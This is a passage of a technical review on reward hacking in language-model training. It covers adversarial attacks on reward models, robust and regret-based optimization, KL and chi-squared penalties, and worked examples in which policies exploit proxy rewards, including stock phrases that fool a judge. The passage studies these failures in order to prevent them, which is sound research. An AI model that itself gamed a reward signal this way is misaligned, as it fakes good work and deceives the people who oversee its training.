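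*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ systematically in the values they favour, even when the preference data are the same. This suggests that two reward models are more likely to share exploits when they are built on the same language model. As with ensembles, different pretraining should help but would not remove every shared error. Adv-RM's attacker is not rewarded for finding responses that both models score highly, so people would have to look for shared exploits by reading a sample of the unusual ones.

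An attacker may also fail because it is too weak. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, the attacker and the final policy both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so the experiments did not test an attacker against a more capable policy. If the final policy is larger or trains for longer, it could write responses that the attacker never tried. A developer who stopped once the attacks no longer worked would then have stopped too early. None of these papers measures this risk, but it follows from how the search works.

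Like a small audit, even an equally capable attacker can miss rare exploits. If an attacker makes four independent attempts on each of 128 prompts and all 512 fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is about 0.6%. At that rate, a training run that draws 100,000 responses would produce nearly 600 successful exploits.

The attacker and the final policy are also rewarded for different things. Adv-RM's attacker gets the most reward for responses that the second model scores very low, such as gibberish, while a policy in training needs only a slightly higher score than its current answers get. The over-optimized policies in Bukharin and colleagues' comparison drifted toward heavy formatting instead. Repairing the flaws that the attacker found did delay hacking by other policies, so the attacker and those policies must exploit some of the same flaws, but the attack could miss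 milder shortcuts.

Developers can make a failed attack more informative by starting attackers from the same model as the final policy, giving them at least as much training, and repeating the search with different second models. They should also include attackers that maximize only the target's score, and have people read the results. Searching the real policy's responses during training removes the remaining difference between attacker and policy, but it can find a flaw only after the policy has begun to exploit it.

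## Optimizing for the worst reward that is still plausible

Developers can find some of a reward model's flaws by attacking it, but they cannot show that none remain. Another option is to accept that the model is probably wrong somewhere and look for a policy that would do reasonably well anyway. Developers set a limit on how wrong the model might be, without having to say where, and optimize the policy's performance under the worst reward within that limit.

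This approach is called *distributionally robust optimization*. It starts from an *ambiguity set* $\mathcal{U}$, the collection of reward functions or data distributions that developers treat as possible, and chooses the policy that does best under the worst member of the set:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\ J_u(\pi).$$

Here $J_u(\pi)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ would earn if $u$ were the true reward. A larger set of plausible rewards protects against larger errors, but also makes the policy more cautious where the reward model is right.

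The set contains different mixes of prompts if developers trust the reward but don't know which prompts people will send, and different reward functions if they doubt the reward itself. Only a set of reward functions deals directly with an unknown shortcut, because a shortcut is an error in the reward, and changing the mix of prompts doesn't change any response's score.

### A robot that has never seen lava

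An early form of the idea comes from robotics. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward that favours short routes that avoid grass, and she tests it on that terrain. The robot then encounters lava. Her reward function assigns lava an arbitrary value, since any other value would have produced the same behaviour in her tests. A robot that followed the reward literally might drive straight through the lava.

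Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and only for the environment in which she tested it. They assume that a designer with true aims $w^*$ is more likely to write a reward $\tilde w$ if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment $\tilde M$:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\ \big|\ \xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big).$$

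The vector $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a route $\xi$, such as the time spent on grass, and $\kappa$ is the designer's assumed reliability. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over the designer's possible true aims. Under the plausible aims, grass has a similar value, because the tests covered it, but lava ranges from harmless to disastrous. The robot draws a sample of these aims and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample, so it avoids lava without being told to.

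The same method handled a simple form of reward hacking. During training, two sensors both identified the terrain correctly. In the test, one sensor identified some cells as the target while the other identified them as grass. A robot that took the reward literally could go to those cells. The cautious robot went to the target on which both sensors agreed, because a reward based on either sensor would have fitted the training environment equally well. This method doesn't require knowing which signal is real, as long as the robot can find an option that is good by both. Lin and colleagues' annotators presented the same problem, because their data could not separate accuracy from length.

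Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into two difficulties that also affect language models. One is that the result depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, which is also a problem when taking the minimum over an ensemble. An action whose features all happen to be zero gets a reward of 0 under every plausible reward function, so it looks perfectly safe only because of how the features were encoded. They therefore measured rewards relative to a reference, and the reference that worked best was the robot's typical behaviour in the training environment.

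The other difficulty is choosing whether to find one worst case for the whole route or a separate one for each step. Finding one for each step is more cautious, because a different reward can be the worst at each step. Taking the minimum over an ensemble for each response has the same effect. In the robot experiments, the step-by-step version was more reliable, perhaps because the robot worked from a small sample of plausible rewards, few of which gave low values to every kind of terrain.

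Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method can also fail if none of the rewards it considers is close to the true one. It did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that sorted each cell into a familiar terrain type. The robot then had to find a simple reward on the raw sensor readings that explained behaviour planned on the sorted terrain, and to work out how uncertain that reward was.

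### When only the prompts are uncertain

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply robust optimization to changes in the prompts. They first train a reward model for the worst nearby distribution of preference data, then train a policy for the worst nearby distribution of prompts:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{D:\ d(D,D_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

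$D_0$ is the training distribution, $\hat r$ is the learned reward, and $d$ is the total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. In practice, the algorithm gives more weight to the hardest examples in each batch. In a batch of ten comparisons with a radius $\rho$ of 0.2, it moves all the weight from the two easiest to the hardest one, whose share rises from 10% to 30%.

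The choice of radius made a large difference. An ordinary reward model ranked 72.3% of RewardBench pairs correctly on average. The robust version scored 72.9% at a radius of 0.2, a gain about as large as the statistical uncertainty. Its score fell to 61.0% at 0.4 and to 46.4% at 1.0, which is worse than guessing. At a radius of 1.0, the hardest comparison in a batch can get nearly all the weight, and it may be hard only because someone mislabelled it.

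In a single run, robust training at the best radius raised a policy's RewardBench average from 48.7% to 52.3%. RewardBench measures whether the policy assigns a higher probability to the better of two existing responses. It does not evaluate text the policy generates, so it could not reveal an exploit.

The objective itself gives no reason to expect protection from exploits, because $\hat r$ stays fixed while the policy trains. If the policy could choose its answer to each prompt separately, the best answer to each would be the same under every mix of prompts, so an exploit with the highest score would remain the best. Robust training could even strengthen the incentive to use a universal exploit, because it gives extra weight to prompts on which the policy scores badly, and a stock phrase that fools the judge on every question raises the score most on those.

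Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply the same idea within each response. They split a response into up to eight segments at tokens to which the policy had assigned a probability below 5%, since these often mark a new step in the reasoning. Training then gives more weight to the segments with the highest loss. One version limits the reweighting with KL divergence, and the other with chi-squared divergence, which in practice adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses to their mean.

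The chi-squared version raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 18.0% to 22.4%. Accuracy reached only 18.6% when the method treated each response as a single stretch, so dividing responses mattered. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, the KL version raised another model's score from 37.8% to 40.5%, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning did equally well. Each figure comes from one training run. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no formal guarantee against adversarial or worst-case safety failures. Its worst case covers only different weightings of losses the existing reward has already produced.

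Uncertainty about whose preferences will count is closer to uncertainty about the reward. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) consider a policy trained on one population's preferences and used by another. They prove that, under favourable conditions, robust training needs no more data than ordinary training, up to constant and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the data cover those features well. A shortcut that appears only under optimization would violate the coverage assumption.

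### Why minimize regret

When the reward is uncertain, the usual problem is too much caution. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) reduces it by looking for one worst-case reward for the whole policy, and proves that this is less conservative than penalizing each response for its own uncertainty. The robot example involved a similar choice, between whole routes and single steps, but took the opposite option.

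A larger change is to replace worst-case value with worst-case *regret*, the gap between what a policy earns and what the best policy would have earned under the same reward. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) uses this criterion for decisions with an incompletely specified reward. Suppose a standard answer is worth 0.3 under both of two plausible rewards, while an ambitious answer is worth 0.9 under one and 0.2 under the other. Worst-case value favours the standard answer, by 0.3 to 0.2. Worst-case regret favours the ambitious answer, because it could be at most 0.1 worse than the standard one, while the standard answer could be 0.6 worse than the ambitious one.

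Regret also doesn't depend on where the reward's zero is set, since adding a constant to every response's reward raises both sides of the comparison equally. If a policy's worst-case regret is 0.1, no other policy can beat it by more than 0.1 on average. Under Regan and Boutilier's definitions, this guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set.

Wang and colleagues bring the criterion to language models. For a prompt with possible responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$, let $\hat r$ be the list of proxy rewards, $s$ a possible list of true rewards, and $\langle\pi,s\rangle=\sum_i\pi_i s_i$ the policy's average reward. Their objective is

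$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{s:\ \sum_i|s_i-\hat r_i|\le\delta}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}\,\langle\pi',s\rangle-\langle\pi,s\rangle\Big].$$

The budget $\delta$ limits the total error over all responses to the prompt, and the whole error may fall on one of them. For any given policy, one worst case is always that a single response $i$ is worth $\delta$ more than its score. The best policy would then always give that response and earn $\hat r_i+\delta$, while the current policy earns $\langle\pi,\hat r\rangle+\delta\pi_i$. The worst-case regret is therefore

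$$\delta+\max_i\,(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\langle\pi,\hat r\rangle.$$

The middle term is largest for a response with a high score and a low probability. To keep it small, the policy must give some probability to responses that score nearly as well as the best one.

### The water-filling rule

Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy has a simple form. Number the responses from highest score to lowest. There is a threshold $t$ such that

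$$\pi_i=\frac{\max(\hat r_i-t,\,0)}{\delta}\quad\text{for } i\ge 2,$$

and the top response gets the remaining probability. To find $t$, solve $\sum_i\max(\hat r_i-t,0)=\delta$. If the responses above that threshold fall short of the top score by more than $\delta$ in total, raise $t$ until they no longer do. The rule resembles pouring water into connected containers, because it brings the quantity $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$ down to a common level for the best responses.

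Suppose three responses score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and the budget is 0.5. Solving $(1.0-t)+(0.8-t)=0.5$ gives a threshold of $t=0.65$. The top response gets $0.35/0.5$, or 70%, the second gets $0.15/0.5$, or 30%, and the third gets nothing because it scores below the threshold. The table compares this rule with standard robust optimization, which maximizes worst-case value over the same set.

| Budget | Threshold | Probabilities, minimizing regret | Probabilities, maximizing worst-case value |
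|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

Standard robust optimization subtracts $\delta$ times the largest probability from the average score. This penalty is the same whichever response has the largest probability, so the method divides probability equally among the few highest-scoring responses. The regret rule gives more probability to responses with higher scores.

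### Turning the rule into a training reward

A language model has far too many possible responses to list, so Wang and colleagues convert the rule into a bonus on the proxy reward:

$$R_i=\hat r_i+\delta\,\frac{\exp\big((\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\hat r_j-\delta\pi_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The bonuses for a prompt add up to $\delta$, and the largest go to responses whose scores are high relative to their probabilities. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the method divides the bonuses. A low temperature follows the exact rule more closely but makes estimates from samples noisier. In the example with a budget of $\delta = 0.5$ and a very low temperature, training settles at probabilities of 70% and 30%. At that point the top response gets a bonus of 0.15 and the second gets 0.35, so both have a total reward of 1.15 and shifting more probability from one to the other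 gains nothing.

The method estimates the bonuses from 16 sampled responses per prompt. It then trains the policy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for its group. The budget grows in proportion to the KL divergence from the reference policy, because the reward model is likely to make larger errors as the policy moves away from that reference.

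Wang and colleagues tested the method on a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, using a small reward model that agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of response pairs. None of the methods compared used a KL penalty. The table gives the highest gold reward each method reached, averaged over five runs. Both kinds of reward are measured as improvements over the initial policy.

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL divergence at that point |
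|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-based, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Regret-based, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble with a disagreement penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Standard robust optimization | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

The regret-based method beat ordinary GRPO by 0.16, while standard robust optimization did much worse than no protection. The simpler implementation of the bonus also did worse than GRPO. All the methods performed similarly when the reward model agreed with the gold model 95.2% of the time.

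These figures may overstate what a developer would gain. Wang and colleagues used the gold model to choose the budget's growth rate and the temperature from a grid of settings. A developer without a gold model could not tune the method this way or stop training at the peak. Wang and colleagues also observe that every method can deteriorate once the policy drifts too far.

### When the top response is an exploit

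Now suppose the response scored 1.0 is an exploit worth 0, and the other two scores are correct. The best policy would always give the second response and earn 0.8. The table includes an extra budget of 1, which equals the error.

| Budget | Probability of the exploit | Guaranteed maximum regret | Actual regret | Actual regret, maximizing worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
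| 0.5 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.16 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Budgets of 0.1 and 0.5 are smaller than the error, so the true reward lies outside the ambiguity set and the guarantee fails. At 0.5, the policy's regret is supposed to be at most 0.21 but is actually 0.56. A budget of 1 restores the guarantee, yet the policy still gives the exploit 60% of the time. Even an unlimited budget would leave a third of the probability on the exploit, because the rule never gives a lower-scoring response more probability than a higher-scoring one.

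Standard robust optimization does better here at budgets of 0.5 and 1. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret rule earns at least as much true reward, but their theorem assumes that the proxy ranks the responses correctly, and here the top-ranked response is an exploit. If that response really were worth 1.0, the regret rule would earn 0.94 at a budget of 0.5, compared with 0.90 for standard robust optimization.

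The bonus can also make a new exploit more attractive. Suppose the policy produces the exploit 1% of the time and the honest second response 90%. With a budget of 0.5 and a low temperature, the exploit receives almost the entire bonus, which raises its reward from 1.0 to about 1.5. The bonus shrinks as the exploit becomes more common, so the method limits how far the policy adopts it, but the policy could discover it sooner.

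The shape of the ambiguity set matters as much as its size. Wang and colleagues also analyse a set that limits the average error on responses like those in the reward model's training data. Imagine a prompt for which 99,999 in 100,000 such responses are honest answers, correctly scored at 0.8, and one is an exploit that scores 1.0 but is worth 0. The average error is only 0.00001. With the limit set at exactly that level, their formulas give very different results for the two criteria:

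- Maximizing worst-case value leaves the exploit about as rare as it is in the data, since any increase in its probability risks a loss larger than the gain in score.
- Minimizing worst-case regret gives the exploit 60% of the probability, since the same limit also allows it to be worth 2, and a policy that never gave it would then miss out on a large reward.

The poor result for standard robust optimization in the experiment therefore doesn't count against worst-case value in general. That version penalized concentration on any response, common or rare. A set of plausible rewards that accounts for the data penalizes reliance on rare responses, and Liu and colleagues use a different set, made up of rewards that correlate with the proxy. Regret is the better criterion if rare, high-scoring responses are usually real improvements, and worst-case value is better if they are usually exploits.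 They may well be real improvements early in training, but optimization makes it more likely that they are exploits.

### Choosing a budget without knowing the error

The budget has to be set before anyone has seen the exploit. Wang and colleagues suggest drawing a small pilot sample of responses from the initial policy, scoring them with both the proxy and a stronger reward model, and using the typical difference between the two scores as the starting budget. This measures the proxy's error on ordinary responses, but a sample this small would almost certainly miss an exploit that appears once in 100,000 draws.

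Letting the budget grow with the KL divergence only partly solves this. A policy that moves entirely onto that exploit has a KL divergence of about 11.5, while the successful policies in the experiment had divergences of 27 or more at their peaks. The divergence measures how far a policy has moved, regardless of whether the change is harmful or useful, so the budget might not be unusually large when a large budget is most needed.

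Setting a very large budget to be safe lowers true reward on every prompt where the reward model is right. Compared with always giving the top response, a budget of 0.5 in the three-response example loses 0.06 of true reward if that response is genuine and gains 0.24 if it is an exploit. It therefore raises average true reward only if the top response is an exploit on more than 20% of such prompts. For a budget of 2, the threshold is 32%. Hedging makes more sense against an exploit that works on almost every prompt, like the stock phrases in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, than against one confined to a few unusual prompts.

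Developers can choose the budget more sensibly if they first decide how badly the reward model might overrate a response, for example by using the largest errors that red-teaming found. They could then check whether the resulting policy would still be acceptable. If it would not, as when the policy still gives an exploit half its probability, they need something other than a larger budget.

One option is to ask a person for more information where it matters most. Regan and Boutilier use the worst-case calculation to choose the questions, such as whether an outcome is worth at least a certain amount. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. In the example, if a person said that the top response was worth less than 0.5, it would immediately rank below the honest answer, which no budget could achieve. The calculation can point to a suspicious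 response only after the policy has produced it, so developers would have to keep asking such questions while the policy trains.

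## What limits on the policy's movement can guarantee

Developers who optimize for the worst plausible reward have to guess how wrong the reward model might be. They know far more about the policy, because they can compute the probability it assigns to any response and compare that with the reference policy's probability. Limiting this difference requires no knowledge of the shortcut, so it could in principle provide a guarantee before training starts. The guarantee would depend on how developers measure the difference and how the reward model's errors are distributed.

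### Without a limit, almost any proxy can go wrong

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimize without limit. They call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. In their example, a robot cleans a house with three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that gives reward only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. If it gives reward only for the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much.

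That robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, but a language model picks its responses at random, which makes the requirement much harder to meet. Suppose three answers are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, and the proxy ranks them correctly but scores them 0, 0.9 and 1. A policy that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst 40% earns 0.6 on average under both measures. Switching to the middle answer every time raises the proxy reward to 0.9 but lowers the true reward to 0.5.

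Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. In the example, the proxy would have to score the middle answer exactly halfway between the other two. The same result holds for only the policies that do well on the proxy, or only the nearly deterministic ones. Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of policies, but finding one would require knowing the true reward.

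The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts changes of policy that training might never make, so a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. But the theorem means that developers can't get a guarantee just by making a proxy roughly right. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must limit either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimization.

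### How a small test error allows a large loss

Accuracy on test data doesn't provide the guarantee either, because rare errors hardly affect it. If the reward model's only mistake is to give a worthless response a score of 1 instead of 0, and the reference policy produces that response once in 100,000 draws, the reward model's mean squared error on the policy's responses is 0.00001.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that chi-squared divergence limits how much the error can grow as the policy moves. With $e$ as the reward model's error on a response, a simplified version of their result is

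$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|\ \le\ \sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]},\qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1.$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same probability ratio, so it grows much more slowly when a policy adopts a rare response. The table shows both measures for the worthless reply.

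| How often the policy gives the reply | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Largest possible average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 11.5 | 100,000 | 1.00 |

The last column matches the actual error almost exactly, so the inequality cannot be made much tighter without further assumptions. When the policy gives the reply 1% of the time, a thousand times as often as the reference policy does, the KL divergence has hardly changed.

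### When a KL penalty costs almost nothing

In some cases a KL penalty provides no protection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for reward errors with *heavy tails*, meaning the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential function.

Suppose that a response scores above $t$ once in every $t^3$ draws from the reference policy, and that these extreme scores are errors. If a policy moves 1% of its probability onto responses that score above 1,000, its average score rises by at least about 10 points, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.15. If it instead moves 0.001% onto responses that score above a million, its average score again rises by at least about 10 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. By using ever more extreme responses, a policy can reach any average score with a KL divergence as close to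 zero as one likes. Nearly all of its responses stay the same, so its true reward hardly changes unless the few new ones are disastrous.

This doesn't work with light tails. If the probability of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, each of the two moves would have a KL divergence of about 10.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty gains true reward without limit as the penalty weakens. The proof needs independence because errors that only average zero at every level of quality might still vary more among middling responses. The highest scores would then go to middling responses with large errors, and quality would stop improving.

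To see which case applies in practice, they tested two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model. With the larger one, they also scored 16,000 texts that a chat model had continued from a few random tokens. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, though the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model would score as highly as possible. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03 points.

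This is reassuring about those two models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality, so the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse.

Capping the score rules out heavy tails, but not reward hacking: the judge in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run gave only 0 or 1.

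### A guarantee based on correlation

Stronger guarantees require an assumption about how the proxy relates to the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the two are correlated on the reference policy's responses. Let $\tilde z$ and $z$ be the proxy and true rewards, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on those responses. The condition is

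$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\tilde z\,z]=r>0.$$

Write $g=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde z]$ for the policy's gain in proxy reward and $\chi^2$ for its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is at least

$$\frac1r\Big(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Liu and colleagues solve for the worst true reward that satisfies the same condition, which gives a tighter bound:

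$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[z]\ \ge\ r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

This comes from splitting the true reward into two parts. One part, $r\tilde z$, follows the proxy, and the policy's average on it is $rg$. The other part has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ and is uncorrelated with the proxy, but is otherwise unknown. In the worst case, it is lowest for the responses whose probability the policy has raised most. The chi-squared divergence measures how much the policy has changed the probabilities overall. Subtracting $g^2$ removes the part of that change that follows the proxy. This part of the change does no harm because the unknown part of the reward is uncorrelated with the proxy.

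Both bounds are positive under the same condition, $g>\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$, so the policy's gain in proxy reward must be large compared with the square root of its chi-squared divergence. This suggests training on the proxy reward minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with a smaller multiple if the correlation is higher.

A chi-squared penalty also stops the heavy-tailed exploit. Moving 1% of the probability onto scores above 1,000 gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. Moving 0.001% onto scores above a million gives 100 million, even though the KL divergence is smaller.

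### How far best-of-n sampling can safely go

Best-of-n sampling makes it possible to calculate the guarantee exactly. Suppose that the proxy scores of the responses to each prompt follow a normal distribution, and that their correlation with the true reward is 0.8. The gain $g$ is then the average of the largest of $n$ standard normal draws. If a fraction $u$ of responses score below a given response, picking the best of $n$ multiplies that response's probability by $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the square of this ratio over all values of $u$ and subtracting 1 gives

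$$\chi^2=\int_0^1 n^2u^{2n-2}\,du-1=\frac{n^2}{2n-1}-1=\frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}.$$

For $n=8$, the gain in proxy reward is 1.42 and the chi-squared divergence is 3.27. The part of true reward that follows the proxy rises by $0.8\times1.42=1.14$. The other part can fall by at most $0.6\times\sqrt{3.27-1.42^2}=0.67$, so true reward is guaranteed to rise by at least 0.47 standard deviations.

| $n$ | Gain in proxy reward | Chi-squared divergence | Gain from the part that follows the proxy | Largest possible loss from the rest | Guaranteed gain in true reward |
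|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.27 | 1.14 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 1.41 | 1.22 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 15.25 | 1.66 | 1.99 | −0.33 |

The guaranteed gain is highest at $n=4$ and is gone by $n=32$. A negative bound means only that no gain is guaranteed, not that harm is expected. If the true and proxy rewards are jointly normal, the unknown part averages out and the gain at $n=32$ is 1.66.

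The true reward that produces the worst case at $n=32$ closely resembles a hidden exploit. Responses that outscore 90% of the others would be about 1.5 standard deviations better than average, but those that outscore 99.9% would be about 1.8 standard deviations worse than average. The correlation would still be exactly 0.8, so a developer who knew only the correlation couldn't tell this case from the harmless one.

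The safe amount of optimization depends heavily on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the guarantee peaks at 0.18 with two samples and disappears by eight. At 0.9, it peaks at about 0.8 with eight samples and disappears by 64. The guarantee always disappears eventually because $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{n/2}$, while the proxy gain grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

Developers give up some improvement in exchange for the guarantee. At a correlation of 0.8, stopping at four samples guarantees an improvement of at least 0.54 standard deviations and would bring 0.82 in the jointly normal case. Continuing to 32 samples would double the improvement in that case, but would give no protection if the top responses are exploits.

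### Why ordinary training goes past the guarantee

Reinforcement learning usually moves a policy much further than this. The chi-squared divergence is always at least $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}-1$, so it is large even when the KL divergence is modest. If the correlation is 0.8 and a policy has raised its proxy reward by 3 standard deviations, the guarantee can be positive only if the KL divergence is below about 3.3.

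In Wang and colleagues' experiment with regret-based training, policies reached their highest gold reward at KL divergences of about 27 or more. At a KL divergence of 27, the chi-squared divergence is over 500 billion, and the proxy reward would have to rise by more than 400,000 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement in gold reward. The policies did improve, but the correlation between proxy and gold reward could not have guaranteed this in advance.

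### What the penalties achieved in experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on proxy rewards with different penalties. In one task, a policy controls some of the cars in a traffic simulation. The proxy rewards high average speed, but the aim is short journeys. Without a penalty, the policy blocked on-ramps, which let the cars already on the highway move freely. In a chatbot task, they used a larger reward model as a substitute for the true reward.

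In tasks with many steps, it also matters what the penalty compares, because small changes to each action can add up to very different situations. For example, if a policy gives a patient slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in such tasks, almost no form of penalty based only on action probabilities can give a lower bound on true improvement. They therefore also tried penalizing differences in how often the two policies encounter each combination of situation and action. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two approaches are the same.

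The table shows the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic response | Glucose control | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
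| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | (same as above) |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Every penalty prevented the collapse. For the chatbot, the chi-squared penalty did slightly better than the KL penalty, but the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Comparing situations as well as actions brought larger gains. Caution also limited improvement much more in some tasks than in others. In glucose control, the policy with this penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it achieved only about a tenth.

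These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, judged by the true reward, which a developer would not know.

Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximize their tighter bound and compared the results with those of Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared method on the same tasks, plus a small simulation where a robot waters tomatoes. They tried several values for the assumed correlation and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The bounds in the last two columns are in standard deviations of true reward.

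| Task | True reward, reference policy | True reward, chi-squared penalty | True reward, maximizing the bound | Lower bound on improvement, chi-squared penalty | Lower bound on improvement, maximizing the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic response | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
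| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Maximizing the bound raised true reward in all five tasks, but the bound stayed negative in every one, so it did not guarantee any of these improvements. The method made the worst case much less severe but gave up some true reward on three of the tasks. An ensemble of reward models reached 16.12 on the chatbot task, less than either method.

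Even these bounds are somewhat optimistic. Liu and colleagues excluded from the worst-case calculation any runs in which a policy reached situations or actions that the reference policy had never produced, because the true reward there could be arbitrarily low. Choosing the assumed correlation by its worst-case result also makes it a tuning parameter, but the theorem requires the actual correlation.

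To estimate the divergence in tasks with many steps, they trained a network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. They prove that the error in the estimated probability ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. In two of the tasks, the network found no behaviour new to the reference policy, but they suspect it may have missed rare events.

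### Matching any policy that the data cover

Another kind of guarantee concerns how much preference data a developer needs. Huang and colleagues measure how well the data cover a policy $\pi$ by its *coverage coefficient*, $C^\pi=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy and 100,000 for a policy that always gives a reply the reference policy gives once in 100,000 draws.

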